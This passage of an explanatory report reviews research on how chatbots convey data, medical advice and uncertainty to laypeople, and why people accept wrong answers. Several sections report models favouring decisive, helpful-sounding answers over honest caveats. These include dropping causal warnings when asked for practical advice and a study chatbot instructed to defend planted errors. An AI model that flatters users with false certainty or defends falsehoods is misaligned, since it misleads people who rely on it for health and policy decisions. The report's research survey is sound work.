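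Other research gives some reason to expect chat interfaces to leave out uncertainty in the data. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models favour sounding helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. It also cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Users in these situations may have the greatest need to know how likely a bad outcome is.

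A few researchers have asked whether models also make climate change look more certain or more severe than the assessments do. Tamang (2025), in *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, gave GPT models statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report and asked how confident they were in each. The models generally reported higher confidence than the IPCC, and higher still when told to answer as a climate scientist. Tamang's short blog post gives no figures, so the gap could be large or trivial. The models may also have rated how probable each statement was rather than how strong the evidence for it is.

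People make similar changes when they summarise. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) traces claims from the IPCC's technical summaries to its summaries for policymakers, and from there to ten large American and British newspapers and other outlets. It covers all six assessments since 1990, with about 114,000 matched pairs of claims. At both stages, the claims shifted towards the more severe end of the evidence but stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. Writers mostly did this by emphasising the larger numbers in a range, and rarely by picking the worst emissions scenario.

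This study used language models to score the claims, not to answer questions, so it doesn't show that chatbots exaggerate. If models tend to overstate climate risks, as Tamang suggests, that could also have affected the scoring. The study does describe what people read without a chatbot, and newspaper readers already get the upper part of the range. A chatbot that draws on the summaries for policymakers or on news stories will probably pass on the same upward shift, while one that searches the technical chapters could avoid it.

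### What gets lost from statistics and studies

Official statistics need caveats as much as climate projections do, though theirs are less well known. Suppose a statistical office estimates unemployment at 4.1% for January to March and 4.3% for the next quarter, each with a margin of error of ±0.3 points. If the two samples are independent, the margin for the difference is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.4 points, so the 0.2-point rise could easily be due to chance. A chatbot that leaves out the margins and says unemployment "rose from 4.1% to 4.3%" quotes both estimates correctly but presents as fact a rise that may not have happened.

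The July 2026 OECD article that warned about lost reference periods and revision notes explains why this matters more as the chain between a statistical office and its readers gets longer. A chatbot has no built-in way to detect that an office has corrected or withdrawn a series, so an old figure can keep circulating without the authority of the office that published it. Sometimes the answer doesn't name the office, so readers can't go back to the source.

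The most striking evidence the article cites is a 2025 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The article doesn't measure how often chatbots leave out a reference period or a footnote, but a retraction is the most serious caveat a paper can have, so ChatGPT probably missed milder ones as well. However, a model with web search could look up a paper's status, and a reader with an old printout wouldn't know about a retraction either.

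*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measures how often caveats disappear when language models summarise research. For example, if a study finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 middle-aged men, a summary that says the drug "lowers blood pressure" extends the result to everybody and to the future. Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for such changes. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the original texts, and the three worst did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

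They also compared models with people who had summarised the same kind of research, and the models' summaries were much more likely to contain a broad generalisation. Science journalism loses caveats too, and it did so in covering this comparison. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* put the difference at nearly five times for some chatbots. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which exaggerates the difference when an error is common. If 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 35% for the models, or 3.5 times as many. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the comparison with human experts to all 4,900 summaries, although most of that analysis compared the models' summaries with the original papers.

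According to Live Science, chatbots were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked for accuracy. A user who adds "be accurate" to a request may therefore feel safer but get a less careful summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, though the newest in the study date from early 2025. The UNESCO results suggest that much newer models still have difficulty judging what evidence supports. That is a different task, so repeating the original test on current models would be more informative.

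### How people read probability words

Even if a chatbot passes on "very likely", the user may not interpret it as the IPCC intended. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues (2014) had people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports, in 17 languages, and estimate the probabilities. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, for both likely and unlikely events. Somebody who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, when the IPCC means at most 10%.

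When people read "very likely (greater than 90%)" instead of the words alone, their estimates came closer to the official definitions, and they distinguished better between the terms. The results were similar in every country. A separate list of definitions is less effective. In an earlier American experiment, Budescu, Broomell and Por found that people continued to misjudge the terms even when they could consult the IPCC's table (*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, 2009). A chatbot that puts the number next to the word therefore helps its users more than one that links to the definitions.

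Language models interpret these words in their own way, so a term can change meaning twice on the way from the IPCC to the user. Kejriwal (2026), in *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI*, reports that models often don't match people on words such as "maybe" and "probable". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports better results. All the models it tested put the words in the right order and agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but a few couldn't reliably turn words into numbers and back again. The two findings are compatible, since a model can rank "likely" above "possible" and still attach a different percentage to it than most people would. Using numbers instead of words avoids the problem where the source provides them.

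Some words also suggest more than a probability. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) describes University of Essex research with more than 4,000 people in the United Kingdom. Certain IPCC terms, including "unlikely", made people think that scientists were divided or that their predictions were extreme or implausible. The IPCC's definition of "unlikely" includes an event with a 20% chance, but "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, while "unlikely" sounds like a reason to dismiss it. The choice of wording could determine whether a council officer plans for a severe flood.

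### Whether caveats confuse people

The findings on probability words show that people misread verbal caveats and that some wording makes scientists look less reliable than they are. This supports part of a common objection to caveats, which is that they only confuse people or make them distrust the figure, so a chatbot might as well leave them out.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, using figures on topics such as global warming and immigration. Some people saw only the figure. Others also saw a numerical range, or a statement in words that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. In one of the experiments, people read the figures as part of the news on the BBC News website.

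People who saw a caveat recognised that the figure was more uncertain. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the caveat was verbal. This drop isn't necessarily bad, because a reader who relies a little less on an uncertain figure has understood it correctly.

The objection therefore applies mainly to vague verbal hedges, which experts also write. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* criticises the National Academies' 2025 report for nearly always treating uncertainty as a yes-or-no matter, for example by calling the benefits of adaptation "uncertain" without indicating how uncertain they are. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it ends its answer with a reminder that projections are uncertain, because the user can't tell whether the figure might be off by a tenth of a degree or by three degrees.

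These experiments are limited evidence about chat interfaces. People saw one caveat at a time, in a sentence or a short text, whereas a chatbot may produce several paragraphs with a warning in each, and readers may well skip the warnings. The experiments on trust used estimates of current or past facts, which may be easier to accept as approximate than a projection for 2050. None of the experiments measured how people's decisions changed, only their understanding and trust.

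The range matters most when the council officer makes her decision. If she plans for the average warming of 1.55 °C, the town will be warmer than she planned for in three of the six combinations of model and scenario. A more useful answer would be that summers around 2050 will probably be 0.8 to 2.5 °C warmer on average than today's, depending on emissions and on which model is right, and that a single summer can be about 2 °C hotter or cooler than that average.

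## What laypeople achieve when they consult a chatbot

Most tests of chatbots start with a complete question that researchers have written and end when the model answers it. A real user first has to put the problem into words, and afterwards has to decide what to do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls leaving out this first step the "preformulation gap". In ChatGPT Health's triage test, for example, the clinicians who wrote the scenarios had already chosen which symptoms to mention.

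The decision people make after consulting a chatbot matters just as much. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. To find out whether a chatbot improves such decisions, researchers have to randomly assign some people to use it and let the others use whatever they normally would.

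### A trial with 1,298 people

In a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what laypeople achieve when they consult a chatbot about medical problems. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that start at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right response, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to.

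The participants were 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, who each played the patient in one or two scenarios. Three groups could talk to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a step on the scale and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions in an answer counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

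When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, about 47% of the control group's would be. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

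The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they chose what to do, with or without a chatbot. About 43% of all answers matched the doctors' choice, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases, so even a user who followed their advice would often have gone to the wrong place. Getting to the right place usually matters more to somebody who is ill than naming the condition.

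The trial compares chatbots with search engines and people's own knowledge. None of the groups could ask a doctor, so it can't show how much worse people did than they would have with a specialist. The doctors who wrote the scenarios agreed on every answer, but only because they had rewritten the scenarios until they agreed.

### Where the correct answer got lost

The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage:

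| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average drops by about 26 percentage points between the first row and the second, largely because participants left out facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

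Two participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o and got different advice, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care, but advised the other to rest in a dark room and consider taking a painkiller. The omission may have affected the advice, since sudden onset is an important warning sign. But a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention in any case, and the model could have asked how the headache began.

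The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In another, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to somebody in Britain. Some participants recovered from a model's mistake. In the kidney stone scenario, for instance, one person corrected Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

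The second loss was larger, at 34 points or more. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants chose only slightly better than chance. When a model named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer contained one at most about half the time.

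A person who reads that a headache could be caused by migraine, tension or meningitis has little basis for choosing between them. A doctor would explain that meningitis is the least likely of the three but has to be ruled out tonight. A list of correct possibilities doesn't replace this part of a specialist's work.

Neither loss shows up in the usual tests. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. Tests in which a language model played the patient didn't predict the human participants' results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

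### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Pu and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT Health's answers include a request for more information, which could reduce the first loss. The second loss depends less on the model's knowledge, so improving that knowledge wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

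The participants were also playing a role rather than actually ill, though it isn't clear which way this affects the results. A person with a real headache knows whether it came on suddenly, while a participant had to find that detail in a text and decide it was worth mentioning. But participants also had a doctor's clear description of their symptoms, which real patients lack.

Search engines compared better with chatbots in the Oxford trial than tests without users would suggest. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) put 150 health questions to four search engines and seven language models. The models answered about 80% correctly and the search engines 50–70%, often missing because many of the results didn't address the question. Participants in the Oxford trial didn't benefit from the models' advantage. One possible reason is that a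 search takes people to a page such as the health service's own, where someone has already listed the symptoms that matter and when to call an ambulance.

A larger trial could show whether this still holds. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China planned to enrol 6,360 people, according to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025). Each person read one of 48 scenarios and answered without help, then answered again after using either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Comparing the two answers shows how much each tool changes a person's mind, and in which direction. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to be public yet.

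### Asking questions before answering

Doctors take a patient's history before they give advice, and good librarians hold a reference interview. The equivalent in a chat interface is a clarifying question about something the user left out that would change the answer.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how experts handle laypeople's questions. Experts "zoom in" when they need details, "zoom out" to establish the person's overall goal, and "reframe" a question that is ambiguous or rests on a false assumption. For example, asking when a headache began is zooming in, while a statistician who asks why someone wants a county's diabetes rate is zooming out.

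The team, all at Google, interviewed 33 people who had health questions of their own. Many valued being asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded study, 130 other people tried both an ordinary version of Gemini and one trained to seek context. They rated the second more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. But the study did not measure whether the answers were right.

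*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), another Google study, did measure accuracy. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two asked the standard medical-history questions, such as when the problem started, where it is, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse. The last two chose their own questions.

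Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses, which Breda and colleagues counted as correct if the top five included the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a health care provider. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with questions the model chose itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fixed list of questions, which any developer could add, therefore seems to recover much of what users leave out. The first standard question would have established that the headache in the Oxford scenario came on suddenly.

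The chatbot also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations. In 517 cases, its list was more likely to contain the reported diagnosis (odds ratio 2.56). The two did about equally well when the clinicians felt sure of their list, and the chatbot's advantage came from cases in which they felt unsure. This is impressive for an old model, but the clinicians were at a disadvantage because they couldn't question or examine the patient. Doctors who are unsure normally examine patients and order tests.

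Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, and some already had the diagnosis when they started, which may have affected how they described their symptoms. Accuracy was similar (72.6%) among 1,509 people recruited from the general population, so the result doesn't seem to depend on owning a fitness tracker. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether they did better than they would have with a search engine.

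More importantly, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not the participant's conclusion. Their results therefore address the first loss in the Oxford trial but not the second. A list of five possibilities could even make the second loss worse, since people had trouble choosing from an average of 2.21.

More information doesn't prevent all of the model's errors either. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* compared the models' answers based only on a patient's main complaint of low back pain with their answers based on a structured questionnaire. The questionnaire generally improved the preliminary diagnoses, but the models still tended to miss some dangerous causes.

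When a chatbot asks its questions also matters. *CARE-Bench* describes how chatbots often answer a vague question about symptoms with one long text that combines self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. A reader can't tell from it whether to stay at home or go to hospital. In such cases, the paper recommends a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning, and the full advice later. By that standard, a chatbot that adds a question to the end of a complete answer asks it too late.

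### How clarifying questions change the way people read

People may check an answer less carefully after a chatbot has asked them questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. Half the participants answered two clarifying questions before they got a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away.

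Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who needed a smart lock installed within a week might get a plan that took two weeks. The researchers prepared all the text in advance, so both groups saw the same errors. The recommendations always respected the preferences people gave in their answers, such as wanting to install the lock themselves.

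| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Those who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt better understood, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

The questions made people more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so people didn't become noticeably worse at telling them apart. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because without questions the assistant had to guess people's preferences, which gave them more reasons to ask for changes. Participants pointed out the error in 38% of wrong recommendations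 without questions and 30% with them, but that difference could be chance.

A comparison within the group that answered questions leaves less room for other explanations. These participants accepted 60% of the wrong recommendations when the error concerned a topic they had been asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. They pointed out the error in 23% of cases when they had been asked about the topic, and in 37% when they had not. People seem to have taken a question about installing the lock as a sign that the assistant had handled the installation properly.

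Because the researchers fixed the quality of the recommendations, the experiment leaves out the main benefit of clarifying questions, which is that they can make answers more accurate. The two effects can be combined in a hypothetical example. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 answers right without questions and 75 right with them, and people accept answers at the rates in the table:

- Without questions, they accept 39% of 40 wrong answers, or about 16.
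- With questions, they accept 52% of 25 wrong answers, or 13.

If clarifying questions didn't improve accuracy, people would accept 52% of 40 wrong answers, or about 21. At these rates, the questions would reduce the number of accepted errors only if they prevented more than a quarter of the wrong answers. The improvement Breda and colleagues found might be large enough, but people may read advice about their own symptoms more carefully than a recommendation for earbuds.

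### Patients, clinicians and researchers get different evidence

What users say about themselves can also affect what a chatbot finds. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, took 20 questions from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose experts search for all the sound studies on a treatment. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find studies on each question. In each request, the user claimed to be a patient, a clinician or a researcher, and the rest of the wording stayed the same. For example, the patient might have high blood pressure and be considering a weight-loss drug, the clinician might treat such patients, and the researcher might be reviewing the evidence.

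The chatbots gave patients an average of 36.1% of the studies in the Cochrane reviews, clinicians 38.6% and researchers 42.8%. The reviews included 22 studies on average, so a patient got one or two fewer than a researcher. The choice of chatbot made a much bigger difference. GPT-5.5 found 63.1% of the studies, Claude 37.0% and Gemini 17.3%.

The chatbots were more likely to find large trials than small ones, with the odds rising 50% each time the number of participants doubled. This is reasonable if a reader wants the most reliable evidence, but it can leave out most of what is known about a treatment studied only in small trials.

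The effect of the stated role probably matters little to actual patients. Few patients ask for a list of individual studies, and every request in the experiment told the chatbot not to use reviews. A patient would usually be better off with the Cochrane review, in which experts have already weighed the studies. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the advice changed when the evidence did. Still, a specialist searching for a patient doesn't look for fewer studies because the patient isn't a researcher.

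### Preparing for a doctor's appointment

The losses in the Oxford trial matter less if a doctor sees the patient afterwards and can ask what the chatbot didn't. Many patients already use chatbots alongside seeing a doctor. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a four-week diary study of 25 patients. They used language models to understand medical terms, communicate better with their doctors, get emotional support and sometimes negotiate a decision. The study didn't check whether the information they got was correct.

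*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to see a specialist either directly or after talking to PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations were 28.7% shorter after PreA, at 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. Specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 on average with PreA and 1.73 without it, and patients who used PreA found it easier to communicate. Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those who had help from staff.

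Here the specialist was still involved, and the chatbot did part of the interview. Saving a little over a minute is significant when a consultation lasts less than five minutes, but none of these measures shows whether the specialists made better diagnoses.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a doctor's visit. It asks why they are going, explains what is likely to happen, helps them list questions for the doctor and writes a summary. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 American adults who used Google's health app talked with either this chatbot or a plain one based on the same model.

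Of those who answered a survey straight afterwards, 73.8% of the first group felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the second, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%. Three doctors reviewed 272 completed conversations without knowing how the study was designed. They judged 67.2% of the preparation chatbot's conversations to be comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the plain chatbot's. They rated both chatbots highly for safety, with no significant difference.

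These are good results for a structured conversation, and they agree with Breda and colleagues' finding that a chatbot does better when it leads the conversation. But they don't show that a chatbot is better than nothing, because everyone used one. A printed list of suggested questions would also have been a fair comparison. Some clinics already hand these out, and earlier research has found that they lead patients to ask more questions. The surveys also covered only about half of the conversations, and people who liked the chatbot may have been more willing to answer them.

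It is still unknown whether the preparation improved the visits. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported seeing a clinician. Among them, 71.7% of the preparation group and 69.2% of the other group had raised the topics they had prepared, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size.

Tan and colleagues also compared patients' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations and found no significant correlation. Patients' satisfaction, including how well prepared they felt, is therefore a poor guide to whether the chatbot covered what mattered.

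## Why wrong answers are accepted

People who are satisfied with a chatbot's answer have little reason to check it, whether or not it is right. Psychologists began studying a similar problem in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over more of the work of watching instruments and recommending actions. They call it automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the aid didn't flag.

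### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice from an aid, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the aid gave no warning.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an error of commission in a hospital. A patient was supposed to get 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The nurse who took the medicine from the ward's automated dispensing cabinet noticed that the screen didn't match the patient's medication record, but believed the screen. The patient received 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug, instead. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

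A patient makes an error of omission if she asks a chatbot about the flagged values in her blood test and so never looks at an unflagged value that has risen by 50% since last year. This can happen even if everything the chatbot tells her is true.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues demonstrated both kinds of error in simulated flight. In one study, professional pilots acted on a false engine-fire warning although other instruments showed that the engine was fine. In a laboratory study, students did a simplified flying task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments for them and some without. Students with the computer missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when the gauges in front of them showed otherwise. Students without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

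*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An aid should add to people's own checking, but if they stop checking for themselves, they rely on the aid alone.

### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes automation bias largely to how people divide their attention. When an aid is usually right, checking it rarely reveals an error, and other tasks compete for attention. People therefore check less and miss the evidence when the aid is wrong. The review found the bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions can't prevent it.

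Some people look at the evidence without taking it in, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which participants followed wrong advice even after opening information that was enough to show the advice was wrong.

The nurse did see the contradiction, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) attributes part of the bias to people's tendency to save mental effort and to accept advice more readily when it confirms what they already believe. A patient who hopes her results are harmless may find it easy to believe a chatbot that says they are.

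The attention account also fits a busy pilot better than somebody at home reading a single answer. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, typically a diagnosis, if it is hard to check whether the aid is right. Answers to most questions about specialist data are hard to check in this way. For example, it is hard for a reader to tell whether an unemployment figure has the right denominator.

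Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt searched 13,821 papers on automated aids, many of them in medicine, and reviewed the 74 that met their criteria. Ethical Psychology's *Automation bias* (2026) reproduces their abstract and reports in an added summary that wrong advice from clinical decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. For example, if doctors would otherwise be wrong in 20% of cases, they would be wrong in about 25% when given wrong advice. The review also notes that most studies found better overall performance with such software, since its advice is usually right.

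How much people rely on an aid depends on their trust in it, their self-confidence, their experience with the task, their workload, the task's complexity and time pressure. PSQH notes that people rely less on technology as they gain confidence in their own decisions, but that long familiarity with a system can lead them to doubt their instincts. A layperson with an unfamiliar blood result faces a complex question with no experience and little reason for confidence.

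The reviews seem to disagree about training. Goddard and colleagues say that training users and making them feel accountable for the result can both reduce automation bias, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey say training can't prevent it. Both could be right if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success with attempts to counter the bias, including teaching people about it, showing them the aid's failures and prompting them to verify its advice.

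### What fluent text adds

Most of this research concerned aids that gave an alarm, a drug name or a suggested category. A chatbot writes paragraphs of confident prose that include reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, because fluency can make an answer sound more certain than it should. None of the studies in the review tested this directly, so the case for it rests on what chatbots leave out of their answers and how explanations affect readers.

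*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models warn users that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. Four leading models from early 2026 received six scenarios about companies using AI, each with a statistical relationship too weakly supported for a causal conclusion. The models pointed out the problem in 91.7% to 100% of responses when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice about the same data. Of the 200 responses to prompts asking for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, only one included the warning.

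The models could evidently still detect the problem. When asked to reconsider the judgment in terms of causal relationships, they expressed the missing caution in at least 71% of cases. But a manager who doesn't know that the data can't show a cause has no reason to request this. All six scenarios came from one field, so the rates could be quite different for health or climate questions. Still, a user who intends to act on an answer needs the warning more than one writing an academic critique.

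Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations of how a model reached its answer often made the system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who knew little about AI.

Radiologists have benefited from explanations, however. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice on cases, with its mistakes left in. Some got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, others got a list of five possible diagnoses, and others got step-by-step reasoning. The last group did best overall. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan and find the one that is wrong, but a patient usually can't, so the reasoning may just be more competent-sounding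 text to her.

Other sources give readers more reasons to doubt an answer than a chatbot does. A page of search results shows several websites, which may disagree. A statistical table has column headings and footnotes, and a doctor may hesitate or say that a question is outside her field. A chatbot usually merges its material into one text, with much the same tone for a figure from an official database as for a guess, so the reader can't tell which parts are well supported.

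### How people work with planted errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did on screen to study overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*). The 77 participants, recruited at two universities, ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task.

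Liu and colleagues gave participants help from a chatbot based on GPT-4, but planted errors in its answers, including 11 in its summary of an article and 20 in its travel advice. They also instructed it to defend the errors. One defence was that matches are essential on the moon because oxygen is limited, although a match won't burn without oxygen. Participants could have caught the errors by using common sense, rereading the article or searching the web. The researchers measured overreliance by how far the errors affected the finished work.

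Participants who kept more errors tended to work differently:

- When planning the trip, they pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit it. The more careful participants pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text afterwards.
- When ranking the survival items, they went back to the chatbot's list for each item. The more careful participants read the list once and then did the ranking themselves.
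- They were less likely to begin by reading the task closely. Several careful participants said they had formed a rough idea of the answer before they consulted the chatbot.

A small group in the ranking task paused for a long time, typed a question to the chatbot and then accepted its answer. Their doubts were justified, but they raised them with the same chatbot that had made the error. A real chatbot might have corrected itself when questioned, since nobody would have told it to defend a falsehood, but it might also have repeated the error.

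These patterns are correlations, and some come from very few people. The hesitation pattern involved only nine. The analysis started with 154 clusters of behaviour, of which 18 stood out for high or low overreliance, so the details may not hold up in another sample. Copying text without editing it isn't necessarily a mistake if the text is right. But having one's own expectation of the answer is a plausible safeguard, because it makes a wrong answer easier to notice. Specialists routinely have such expectations. A Moroccan agronomist, unlike most people who ask a climate chatbot, knows roughly how much rain falls near Marrakech.

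### Doctors and flawed advice

Expertise helps people catch wrong answers, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

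| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a difference mainly when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The drop from the middle column to the right-hand column may overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the middle figures above the radiologists' normal performance. The suggestions also came from the researchers rather than a real product, and their 30% error rate is probably far higher than any hospital would tolerate.

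*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

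According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT in both the group with sound recommendations and the group with flawed ones. Three physicians who didn't know which version each participant had received scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

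Those averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on these, it must have got about 62% of the cases with flawed advice right, because the average of 90.5% and 62% is roughly 76%. By this estimate, flawed advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points on the cases it concerned, but they still gave the right diagnosis in most of them, either because they rejected the advice or because they never looked at it.

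The trial shows that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT's advice were not enough to prevent the drop. It doesn't show that physicians would do better without ChatGPT, because everyone had access to it. It also doesn't show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group, and the drop might have been larger without training. The advice contained errors more often than a good current model's would on such cases. This makes the overall loss unrealistic, but it may also have given the physicians more chances to become suspicious.

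### What users do in real conversations

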